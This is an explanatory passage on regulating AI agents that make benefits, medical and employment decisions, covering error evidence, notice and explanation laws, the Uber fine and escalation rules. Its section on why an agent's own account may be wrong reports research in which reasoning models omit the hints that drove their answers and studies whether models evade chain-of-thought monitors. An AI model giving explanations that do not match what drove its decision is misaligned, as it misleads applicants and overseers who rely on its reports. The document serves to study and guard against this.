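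A hundred cases is not much evidence. If a system made a serious mistake in 3% of cases, it would still have a 4.8% chance of getting through 100 without one (0.97 to the power of 100). So 100 cases without an error only support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3%. A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of cases:

| Cases without an error | Error rate is probably below |
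|---:|---:|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 3% error rate may be tolerable when prescribing acne cream, but at the benefits agency, a 3% wrong-denial rate would mean refusing about 215 eligible people every month. Meeting the 95% agreement target is also weaker evidence of reliability than having no disagreements. If physicians disagreed with five of the first 100 prescriptions, the system would meet the target, but its true disagreement rate could be as high as 10%.

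Small trials are also bad at finding problems that affect only some people. A random sample of 100 of the agency's applications would include about 14 from eligible people in Group B. The agent wrongly denies 15% of such applications, yet the trial would have a one in ten chance of showing no wrongful denials in that group.

Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic started with larger numbers. Physicians were to check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to the Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Nolla's first stage is smaller, probably because its treatments are milder and far fewer, even though starting a treatment requires more judgment than renewing one.

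Physicians have disputed whether the stages are enough. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). That review answers the worry about patients in the first stage, but not the American College of Physicians' objection to later stages, when renewals would go out without a physician's prior approval.

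The most useful part of Utah's design may be that a system can lose its permission. According to the state's AI office, missing a benchmark stops a system from advancing, and a critical failure puts every prescription back under physician review. Nolla, the company, must report such a failure within 24 hours. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm.

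The benefits agency could copy much of this, but it would need to define caution differently. Doctronic's software refers uncertain cases to a physician. Physicians thought 31% of these referrals were overly cautious, and the main effect on those patients was probably a delay. A benefits agent that refuses uncertain claims leaves applicants without money. The agency should therefore start by having caseworkers decide every claim while it records what the agent would have done. It could then let the agent approve claims, and only later let it refuse them. A new model or a major prompt change would send the agent back to the first stage.

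With 10,000 applications a month, the agency could collect enough evidence fairly quickly. An office with 50 applicants a month and the same mix of people would have only seven eligible applicants from Group B each month. It would need six months without a wrongful denial in that group just to show that the group's rate was below 7%. An office that small should probably leave all refusals to its staff.

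## Who must be told what about an automated decision?

A limit on the error rate still allows some errors. If the benefits agency's agent wrongly refused exactly 7% of eligible people, it would turn away about 500 of them every month, and the agency would not know which ones. Applicants could often spot these mistakes, because they know what they earn and who lives with them, but only if the agency told them what the agent relied on.

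A deployer has to know what the product can and can't do before relying on it, and a regulator needs records of what happened across thousands of cases.

### What applicants learn before and after a decision

Laws on automated decisions use two kinds of notice. The first comes before the decision and discloses that software will play a part. The second comes afterwards, usually when the result is unfavourable. American lenders have sent the second kind for decades under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, whether a person or a computer refused the loan.

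| Law | Before the decision | After the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | A clear notice that the deployer uses such software | Within 30 days of an adverse outcome: the decision, the software's role, the person's rights and how to get more details |
| California | A notice when the business collects the data: the data used, the type of output, the human's role, the right to opt out | On request: how the system processed the person's data, what it produced and how the business used that |
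| US credit law | Nothing about software | Usually within 30 days of a complete application: the refusal and its specific reasons, or how to ask for them |
| EU AI Act | A statement that the person is subject to a high-risk system | On request: the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Australia | A general description in the privacy policy | Nothing specific |

In Colorado, a prominent public posting or link is enough for the first notice, and the details come later, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*. Someone who has been refused can then ask for the software's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. California requires more in the first notice because people may be able to respond by opting out. Its final rules no longer require that notice to explain the system's logic, but a business must still explain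 the logic to anyone who asks for access, according to the National Law Review.

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers to tell people when they are subject to a high-risk system, and Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision that significantly affects them. Article 50 requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI unless that is obvious. It would apply if the benefits agency's agent chatted with applicants, even if the agent decided nothing. The chatbot duty has applied since August 2026, but Article 26 and the other high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before then.

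From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, and which kinds of personal information it uses. A journalist could use these policies to find out which agencies automate decisions, but they won't help an applicant work out why an agency refused her.

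A notice before the decision is most useful to people who have a choice. A benefits applicant can't choose another agency, but if she knew from the notice that software would read her payslip, she could still send a clearer scan or a translation.

### What counts as a reason?

Colorado's act requires a plain-language description of the decision and of the software's part in it. It doesn't mention reasons. The draft rules that the state published in August 2026 add them. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a deployer would have to:

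- give the principal reasons, and not just refer to its internal standards or policies
- disclose any score behind the decision and the data that produced it
- identify any fact that led to an automatic refusal, such as a credit score of 580
- say what was missing, if it refused the person because information was incomplete

A deployer that can't accurately explain the principal reasons for a decision would not comply. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concludes that employers could not use a tool in Colorado if its vendor can't supply the reasons for an individual result.

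The draft is less strict about how specific a reason must be, and accepts "the applicant's health condition information" as enough. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who filed a comment on the rules, objects in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that a category of data is not a reason. An applicant who learns that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate, but one who learns that the employer recorded four months of experience when the minimum was twelve can check the record or argue that the employer missed a job.

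American credit law has the same weakness. Under the official commentary on the lending rules, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may say "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. The applicant can probably guess that. But if the lender used a language model to read forty pages of bank statements, a notice that gives "bank account information" as the reason could mean almost anything.

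The attorney general has to adopt Colorado's rules by 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect. A revised draft came out on 6 October and had a public hearing on 26 October, but in late November it was unclear whether a final version existed. Business groups want more time. In its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asks for at least twelve months after publication, and notes that the state has so far offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The privacy group EPIC thinks the draft is too weak and would let deployers go on avoiding responsibility. If the rules came late, deployers would still have to give people the notice the act requires, but it would be debatable whether that notice had to include reasons.

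### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered what an explanation must contain in its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had produced the assessment, how it had reached the result. Dun & Bradstreet invoked trade secrecy.

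The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions like this one. The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. A formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested that telling the person the extent to which different data would have led to a different result might be enough.

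The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much to disclose. Colorado's approach is simpler and weaker. A deployer in Colorado may withhold a trade secret if it tells the person that it has done so, and the person must then rely on the attorney general to act.

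The judgment has had some influence outside Europe. In May 2025, the California Privacy Protection Agency added it to the file for its own rules (*Notice of Modifications to Proposed Text*, 2025).

### What deployers need from providers

A deployer must understand a system to explain it, so Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, when it may fail and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. The instructions must also explain how to interpret the output and how to collect the logs. If the provider of the benefits agency's agent had tested it on foreign payslips and disclosed the results, the agency could have kept cases involving foreign payslips with caseworkers from the first day.

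Colorado requires a similar but shorter set of documents, and also requires providers to announce any update likely to change the results materially, including changes to default settings and model parameters. Deployers then know when to repeat their tests. However, the provider only has to give notice "within a reasonable time", which could be after people have been refused under the update. The agency would do better to require in its contract, say, 30 days' warning before the provider changes the model.

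Agents often contain another company's language model, so the information has to pass through several companies. Colorado's August draft would require a company that builds a product on someone else's model to obtain the documentation and pass it on. This works only as well as the model developer's original documentation, and the developer of a general-purpose model may know a lot about the model but nothing about payslips.

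### What regulators can inspect

An individual notice can't show whether an agent treats groups differently. Someone has to compare many decisions to see that. Every notice that says "Your income is above the limit" may accurately report what the agent found, even if the agent misreads far more payslips from one group. The reasons given can also differ between groups, as with the mortgage model that gave "Other" as the reason far more often to applicants from Hispanic neighbourhoods.

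The EU will require providers to register most high-risk systems in a database, and public authorities to register their use of them. Regulators can use the database to find these systems, but they need logs to find out what happened in a case. High-risk systems must generate logs automatically, and deployers must keep them for at least six months. Colorado requires deployers to keep records for three years. These must include what is reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance, but the state doesn't otherwise specify what deployers must record about each decision. In California, businesses must report to the privacy agency by 1 April 2028 on the risk assessments they carry out in 2026 and 2027, and keep each assessment for at least five years, according to Mondaq's *California's ADMT Regulations*.

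Six months is a short time to keep logs of benefits decisions. If an applicant finds a mistake when she files her taxes the following spring, the log might already be gone. Keeping logs longer increases the risk that someone steals the payslips and medical letters they contain. The benefits agency could keep the full log until the appeal deadline, and after that keep only the facts the agent recorded, the rule it applied and the version that was running.

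If the provider retires a model after a year, its version number becomes less useful, because nobody can run the model again to see why it refused someone. Any test that needs the original model has to happen before then.

### Why an agent's own account may be wrong

Asking the agent why it refused an application would be the easiest way to write a notice, but the notice might then give the wrong reasons, however fluent the answer. A language model generates an explanation as it does any other text, by predicting what comes next, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation matches whatever produced the decision.

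Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether this reasoning discloses what influenced the answer. Models answered multiple-choice questions first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very likely caused the switch. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. In the rest, the reasoning gave other grounds for the hinted answer.

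These hints were artificial and the models are now old, but Claude 4 Sonnet did not mention race or gender either in Karvonen and Marks' more realistic résumé tests. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both and justified each with different facts. This happened in 13% of pairs with GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first.

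*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence on the other side. It argues that written reasoning is much more informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without it, because the model then has to write out the steps it actually uses. This is encouraging for complicated investigations but less so for benefits decisions, since a model can compare an income with a limit, or be biased against an applicant, without writing anything down.

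An agent's written reasoning is still worth keeping in the log, because an improper remark, such as one about the applicant's nationality, is a good reason to investigate. The lack of such a remark is weak evidence that nationality played no part.

### What can support an explanation instead

A more reliable explanation comes from records and tests that don't depend on the agent's own account. The agency can start with the facts the agent took from the file, citing the document and page for each, and then give the rule. If ordinary software compares the recorded income with the limit, the agency knows exactly how that step works, and the language model can make mistakes only in reading the documents. This design suits benefits, where the law sets most of the conditions, but it wouldn't work for choosing the best of 300 job applicants.

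Where the model makes the judgment, the agency can test which facts would alter the result if they were different. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, partly because they don't require disclosing how the model works. Suppose the agent refuses an applicant and gives excess income as the reason. The agency runs the file again with an income below the limit and everything else unchanged. If the agent approves the application, the income mattered. If it refuses again, the stated reason is at best incomplete. Because agents can give different answers to the same file, the agency should run both versions several times.

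Testing one fact at a time can miss the reason for a decision. If an applicant's income and savings are both over the limit, lowering only one still leads to a refusal, so neither seems to matter. The agency has to test them together and mention both in the notice. Several different changes may also each reverse a decision, and the deployer chooses which to disclose. "You would qualify if you earned 50 euros less" and "you would qualify if we counted your second child" may both be true, but only the second reveals a possible mistake. A notice should prioritize facts that the agency might have got wrong.

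The agency can use these tests to set an operating limit for explanations. Each month it could take a random sample of refusals, change the facts cited in each notice so that they no longer count against the applicant, and run the files through the agent again. The limit might be that the agent approves at least 95% of the changed files. If the agent approved fewer, staff would write the notices until the agency had found the cause. This checks only whether the stated facts determined the refusal, so the agency would still have to re-examine files to find out whether those facts were true.

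### A model notice

Suppose the agent refuses an applicant from Group B after reading a payslip from abroad. The notice might look like this:

> We refused your application for housing benefit (reference 40718) on 11 May. An AI agent, version 3.2, read your documents and made this decision. No member of staff checked it. It refused your application because we recorded your income as 3,000 euros a month, and the limit for a person living alone is 1,800 euros. We took the figure from the payslip dated 30 April that you sent us, but your application form says 1,500 euros. If your income is 1,800 euros a month or less, and nothing else has changed, you qualify. If you think we have made a mistake, you can tell us by 10 June by replying to this letter, calling us or using the link below. You don't need a lawyer or a form. A caseworker who can change the decision will look at your documents again.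 You can also use the link to see and correct all the information we used, and to see where we got it.

The applicant can see immediately that the payslip covered two months, because the notice gives the figure, its source and the conflicting figure on the form. A notice that said "your financial circumstances do not meet our criteria" would have been equally true but would not have helped her. The agent should not have decided the case at all, because the form and the payslip conflicted. Writing notices like this one may help the agency catch such cases.

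The letter leaves out the model's developer and the technical details, which are available through the link. The agency should write the letter in the language it normally uses with the applicant, as Colorado's August draft would require.

### Gaming, trade secrets and unread notices

Deployers worry that people who know how a system works will manipulate it. Crenshaw warns that applicants could use disclosed scores to reverse-engineer the models, and wants businesses to disclose only the categories of data that went into a score. The risk depends on what the system measures. Income limits for benefits are already public, and knowing them doesn't help an applicant lower the income on a genuine payslip. A hiring tool that rewards certain words is easy to game, but that is also a reason to doubt that it measures ability. The worry is strongest for fraud detection, where a list of triggers would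 show fraudsters what to avoid. Colorado's act allows for this by exempting disclosures that would compromise a legally required fraud-prevention programme. Someone the software wrongly flags may therefore learn very little, although a false accusation can harm her more than an ordinary refusal.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection to notices about single decisions. The model notice reveals nothing about the provider's code, training data or prompts. Disclosing scores is harder to justify, since thousands of them could help a competitor copy a model, but one applicant's score reveals very little. Crenshaw has a better case on data sources. The October draft would require deployers to name every source, including those used by a data broker, and would presume that deployers know them. A small landlord who buys a screening report may have no way to find out what the sources were. But if nobody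 can name the source of a false record, the tenant can't get it corrected there, and it will appear again in the next landlord's report. It seems reasonable to make the company that sells the report responsible for tracing the source.

General notices are more likely to go unread than individual ones. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that gave the company their first-born child. Australia's new duty puts its information in privacy policies. A letter refusing someone money probably gets more attention, but people may stop reading after the first line or not understand the rest.

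The agency can test a notice at little cost before adopting it. It could give 50 volunteers the notice and the documents, with a mistake planted in the facts, and count how many find the mistake and know what to do about it. If only 20 do, the notice needs rewriting, even if it contains everything the law requires.

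## When must the system hand a decision to a person?

To prevent a wrongful refusal, a person must review the file before the agency decides. A clear notice helps an applicant spot a mistake, but only after the agency has refused her. Review takes staff time, so a limit on an agent has to specify which cases go to a person, and when.

### Review first, review on request, or no automation

If the agency reviews decisions before they take effect, the agent's refusal is only a proposal until a caseworker confirms it. If a caseworker reviews the refusal only when the applicant asks, it takes effect at once. A ban on automation is stricter than either arrangement, because software may prepare the file but a person has to make the decision.

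Suppose the invented agency's caseworkers correct 60% of the wrongful denials they read. If they read all 3,200 denials before the letters go out, they prevent 264 of the 440 wrongful ones each month. If they read only the files of people who ask for a review, and a quarter of the wrongly denied people ask, they correct 66, and those 66 people go without money until the correction.

Review on request is cheaper mainly because most people don't ask for it, and some don't know they can. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) mentions a Dutch survey in which nearly two in five residents were unaware of their right to human intervention. A letter explaining the right should help, but not if the applicant assumes the computer must be correct.

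### What the laws require

| Law | When a person has to be involved |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Before the decision, unless a contract, consent or a law permits automation |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | On request, for most significant decisions |
| California's privacy rules | From the start if the person opts out, or on appeal if the business offers that instead |
| Colorado's 2026 act | On request after an adverse outcome, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
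| California's health insurance law | Before any denial based on medical necessity, which a clinician must decide |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Never for a single decision, except in biometric identification |

Article 22 of the GDPR bans high-impact decisions made solely by automated means, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards. The benefits agency would probably need such a law, since it has no contract with applicants, and people who need help with rent can't freely refuse consent.

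In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would replace the individual right with a list of conditions that permit automated decisions, PPC Land explains. A company would not be barred from automating a decision just because a person could have made it. Member states may not accept the change. A draft compromise in the Council appeared to drop it, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups. Tar (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package* that members of the European Parliament presented their own first draft in July 2026, with negotiations on amendments due after the summer. The present Article 22 applies until the Council and Parliament agree on a text. The separate law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk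 rules did not change Article 22.

The United Kingdom has already relaxed its version. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to make most significant decisions by software alone. They must inform the person, let them respond, and give them a way to contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A British agency could therefore let an AI agent refuse a housing claim because of a payslip, but would find it much harder to automate a decision on a disability claim that depends on medical letters.

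From January 2027, California's privacy rules give people a right to opt out of automated decisions. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Most businesses will probably prefer the appeal, since they then pay for human review only when someone appeals. Employers also don't have to offer an opt-out from hiring software if they use it only to assess whether candidates can do the job, and it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

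The Colorado General Assembly set a demanding definition of human review but left "commercially reasonable" undefined. A company might argue that a $15 review is unreasonable for a service worth $40, or that it can't handle thousands of requests at once. Someone whose request fails can't sue under the act. Only the attorney general can enforce the right, and until 2030 usually has to give the company 60 days to fix the problem before acting. People can also ask a deployer to correct inaccurate data, but not a prediction or a score.

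California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, comes closest to a ban. Health insurers may use software to review requests for treatment, but not to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified clinician may make those decisions, after considering the patient's history and the treating provider's recommendation. Software may still approve treatment, so the law requires a person only where a mistake would leave a patient without care. The law also mentions delay, which many of the other definitions handle badly.

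The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but it does not require a person to approve every decision. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support. The benefits agency could satisfy both articles while its agent refused 3,200 people a month, provided a trained employee monitored the system and could intervene. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply. The AI Act requires people to confirm individual results only in remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. At least two people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Canada's directive is stricter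 in this respect because it requires a person to make the final decision at its two highest impact levels.

### The Uber case

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaching Article 22. The only larger GDPR fine was for sending Facebook users' data to the United States.

The case covers 2018 to 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automatic decisions. It has not published the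 number of drivers affected.

In 2020 a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, after 171 drivers in France turned to it. The Dutch authority took over the complaint because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million and €290 million for other breaches, and Uber is contesting both.

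Uber rejects the decision. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports its defence:

- Suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and Uber never made them permanent without human review.
- It has never automated any permanent deactivation, including for low ratings.
- Its policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension.
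- The fine is disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

The second point contradicts the authority's most serious finding, and press accounts of it differ. According to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, Uber says it no longer permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone, which would suggest that it once did. The figure of 126 is also less helpful to Uber than it looks, because it covers only one year and one reason and excludes everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud.

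It is harder to judge whether the fine is disproportionate. PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, and the law allows up to 4%. Uber has appealed, and according to the EDPB there was no final court decision as of October. The amount may well change, since PPC Land reports that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines has been annulled in court or is still being challenged.

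Uber has lost on human review before, in a separate case that drivers brought. The company said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each suspected fraud by hand, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown these checks to be "much more than a purely symbolic act" (WageIndicator, *April 2023*). The decisions therefore counted as solely automated (Fountain Court Chambers, 2023), although a lower court had accepted the reviews. Uber's appeal against the fine may similarly depend on whether it has records of what its reviewers did.

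Under the Dutch decision, a person must be involved even in a temporary suspension. That matters for any deployer whose agent suspends something before anyone has investigated. If the benefits agency's agent suspended payments while staff looked into a possible fraud, the claimant could miss her rent before anyone opened the file. Some frauds require a quick response, but one of Uber's grounds for suspension was that drivers had taken unnecessary detours to raise the fare, and that suspicion could surely wait until someone had looked at the trip.

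### Five triggers for escalation

The laws mostly pick out cases by the type of decision. A deployer can use other triggers as well, because a routine type of case can still go wrong. At the benefits agency, a case might go to a caseworker because of:

- The type of decision. The agent may approve claims, but a caseworker decides every refusal and every suspension of payments.
- Irreversibility or value. A caseworker confirms any demand for repayment and any single payment above €5,000.
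- Uncertainty. The payslip and the application form give different incomes, or the risk of a mistake is above a set level.
- Unusual behaviour. The agent opens the tax records of someone unconnected with the claim, or refuses 45% of a day's applications instead of the usual 32%.
- The person's request. An applicant asks for a caseworker, at any stage and without having to give a reason.

IMDA's framework for agents, published in May 2026, has a similar list. It suggests human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, atypical behaviour and anything the user has chosen to check. The "user" is whoever the agent works for, who might want to approve purchases above a certain amount. At the benefits agency that would be the staff, so this checkpoint doesn't help applicants. The list also omits uncertainty, although IMDA suggests showing the approver a confidence score. An organisation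 that uses an agent to decide about other people should add a checkpoint for those people and one for uncertainty.

IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include sending communications and making payments. Taken literally, they would require the benefits agency's staff to approve every letter and payment in all 10,000 cases. The agency can usually recover an overpayment, or at least try to, but a tenant who has lost her flat can't get it back with a late payment. So it makes sense to exempt small payments and routine letters from approval, but not letters that refuse or threaten something.

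An approval should also cover only what the person had in mind. Tencent's coding agent, one of IMDA's case studies, can ask for fresh approval when a command looks suspicious, even if it resembles one the user has already allowed. A caseworker who lets an agent send requests for payslips has not approved a letter that threatens prosecution. X0PA, a recruitment company in another of the case studies, keeps people in charge of both the shortlist and the final choice. Checking only the final choice would miss most of the rejections, since most candidates drop out at the shortlist.

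### When is a review worth its cost?

The uncertainty trigger needs a numerical threshold. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out how to find one for machines that read printed characters. The machine could either name a character or reject it and leave it for someone to handle. If a mistake costs one euro and a rejection costs five cents, the machine should reject any character it has more than a 5% chance of misreading.

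Chow gave rejection a fixed cost. At the benefits agency, reviewers miss some of the mistakes, so the rule also needs the catch rate, which is the share of the system's mistakes that reviewers correct. The symbols are:

- p, the probability that the agent's decision is wrong
- c, the catch rate
- H, the harm that a mistake does
- R, the cost of a review

Without a review, the expected harm is p × H. With one, the agency pays R, and the mistakes that the reviewer misses still do p × (1 − c) × H of harm. The review is worthwhile if it lowers the total:

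R + p(1 − c)H < pH, which simplifies to p × c × H > R

Suppose a wrongful denial does €3,000 of harm, a wrongful approval does €500, reviewers catch 60% of both, and a review costs €15:

| | Average denial | Average approval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance that it is wrong | 13.75% | 1.2% |
| Expected gain from a review | €247.50 | about €3.50 |
| Cost of a review | €15 | €15 |
| Review if the chance of a mistake is above | 0.83% | 5% |

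An average denial should clearly go to a person, and an average approval should not. The threshold for denials is so low that high confidence rarely exempts one from review. The well-calibrated agent was 97% confident in 2,400 of its denials, but a 3% chance of a mistake is still more than three times the threshold, so staff should read those files too.

Reviewing the average denial would be worthwhile even if the harm were well below €3,000. At €300, the threshold would rise to 8.3%, which is still below 13.75%, although the 2,400 confident denials could then go out without review. The catch rate could also fall to about 4% before reviewing an average denial stopped being worthwhile. This assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct denial. If they wrongly overturned 2% of correct denials, the threshold would rise from 0.83% to about 1.4%.

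Who sets the figure for harm matters more. The agency pays the €15, while the applicant bears most of the €3,000 in harm. A deployer that counted only its own costs would never review a refusal, which is the problem with a standard like "commercially reasonable". A regulator should set the figure, or at least approve it.

The rule also works poorly in some cases. A review of a €25 claim can't pay for itself even if the agent is certainly wrong, because 60% of €25 is only €15. The applicant may still reasonably want a person to hear her, so the right to ask for a human review shouldn't depend on this calculation. If reviewers caught only a fifth of the mistakes in Group B, that group's threshold would rise to 2.5%, and the people reviewers served worst would get fewer reviews. It would be better to use the same threshold for everyone and train the reviewers.

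Reading an approval can also reveal a fault that affects hundreds of other files. The formula leaves out this benefit, so the agency should still check a random sample of approvals.

### Why a model's own confidence can mislead

To apply the cost rule to a single case, the agency needs to know how likely the agent is to be wrong about it. The easiest way to get an estimate is to ask the agent, but the percentage it gives can be as unreliable as its explanations.

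Even an accurate confidence figure may cover only part of a decision. With the applicant in the model notice, an agent could be 99% sure that 3,000 euros is above the limit and still make the wrong decision, because her payslip covered two months. The 99% applies only to the comparison with the limit, and the agent made its mistake earlier, when it read the payslip. Small chances of error also add up over several steps. If an agent has an independent 98% chance of getting each of five steps right, it gets all five right only about 90% of the time.

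An agent can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident in some types of cases. Suppose it reports 95% confidence in each of 1,000 decisions and gets 950 right. If 50 of those decisions involve foreign payslips and the agent gets only 35 of them right, its accuracy for these applicants is 70%. The agency therefore has to compare confidence with re-examined results separately for each group and each main type of document.

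The system can also use warning signs that don't depend on the agent's confidence score. Ordinary software can check whether the form and the payslip disagree, whether the payslip has an unfamiliar layout, and whether the agent is untested on documents in the payslip's language. Any of these would be a good reason to call a caseworker, even when the agent's confidence score is high.

### Learning to defer

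An agent's high error rate justifies handing a decision to a person only if the person would make fewer errors. Suppose the agent is wrong about 30% of claims with foreign payslips and 30% of claims with blurred scans. Caseworkers get only 10% of the foreign payslip claims wrong, but they can't read the blurred scans any better than the agent can. A rule based only on the agent's error rate would treat both kinds of claim alike. The agency should instead send the foreign payslip claims to a caseworker and ask applicants with blurred scans for clearer ones.

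*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) proposed learning to defer, a way to train a system to decide some cases itself and hand over those where a person is likely to do better. The training data contain past files, the right answers and people's decisions on the same files. In tests with simulated decision-makers, this could make the combined decisions of system and person more accurate and less biased, even when the simulated people were biased.

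Few agencies have the data this method needs. Caseworkers must have decided the old cases without seeing the agent's answer, and someone must have established which answers were right. What the system learns also goes out of date. If the caseworker who understands foreign payslips leaves, the system will keep sending cases with those payslips to colleagues who don't understand them. Those tests also used simulated people, who didn't get tired or fall behind.

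### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns a confidence score into a guarantee about errors, even if the score is badly calibrated. The benefits agency could use it like this:

- Take 999 past cases that played no part in training the agent and for which staff have established the right answer.
- Record the probability that the agent gave to the right answer in each case.
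- Find the 50th lowest of these probabilities. Suppose it is 30%.
- In each new case, keep every answer to which the agent gives at least 30%.

If the agent gives "eligible" 15% and "not eligible" 85%, only "not eligible" remains and the agent may decide. If it gives them 40% and 60%, both remain and the case goes to a caseworker. As long as new cases resemble the old ones, the remaining answers will include the right one at least 95% of the time.

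This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the agent already gets 94.8% of cases right without referring any to a person. It is also only an average over all cases, so the 500 mistakes a month it would allow could all be wrongful denials.

The agency can reduce wrong refusals by calibrating on eligible people only, separately for each group. For Group B, it would use past cases of eligible people to choose a cut-off that keeps "eligible" among the answers 98% of the time. The agent would then wrongly refuse at most about 2% of eligible people in Group B on its own, or 28 a month instead of 210. The agency can therefore set the escalation rule directly from its limit on the wrong-denial rate, although caseworkers could still wrongly refuse some of the people referred to them.

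The method doesn't limit how many cases go to caseworkers. If the agent can hardly tell eligible people in Group B from ineligible ones, almost all of that group's refusals will need a caseworker. With fewer than 49 past cases, a 98% guarantee is possible only if every case goes to a caseworker. The guarantee also no longer holds when new cases stop resembling the past ones, as they would after the payslip redesign.

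With the agency's present figures, neither learning to defer nor conformal prediction seems worth using for denials. A simpler rule, that a caseworker reads every denial, follows from the cost calculation, and an outsider can easily check it. The two methods would be useful for picking out the few risky approvals, or for denials if the agent improved greatly.

### When no reviewer is available

IMDA suggests that an agent should deny an action by default when its human supervisors are unreachable. This works well when an agent tries to delete a database. At a benefits agency, the same default must not result in applications being denied. If the agent tries to refuse a claim and nobody is there to confirm it, blocking the refusal leaves the claim open, so the applicant receives no money and has no decision to appeal.

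The agency therefore needs a separate default for each kind of action. If the agent proposes to stop an existing benefit, payments should continue until a person has reviewed the case. A new claim could wait up to two weeks for a caseworker, and then the agency would make a provisional payment. If the agent flags an unusually large payment as possible fraud, it could hold the money and alert an employee on call.

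No default makes up for a permanent shortage of staff. Suppose a review takes 20 minutes and the agency has six caseworkers, each with 140 hours a month for reviews. They can review 2,520 of the 3,200 denials each month, so the backlog grows by 680 a month. After six months, more than 4,000 people would be waiting.

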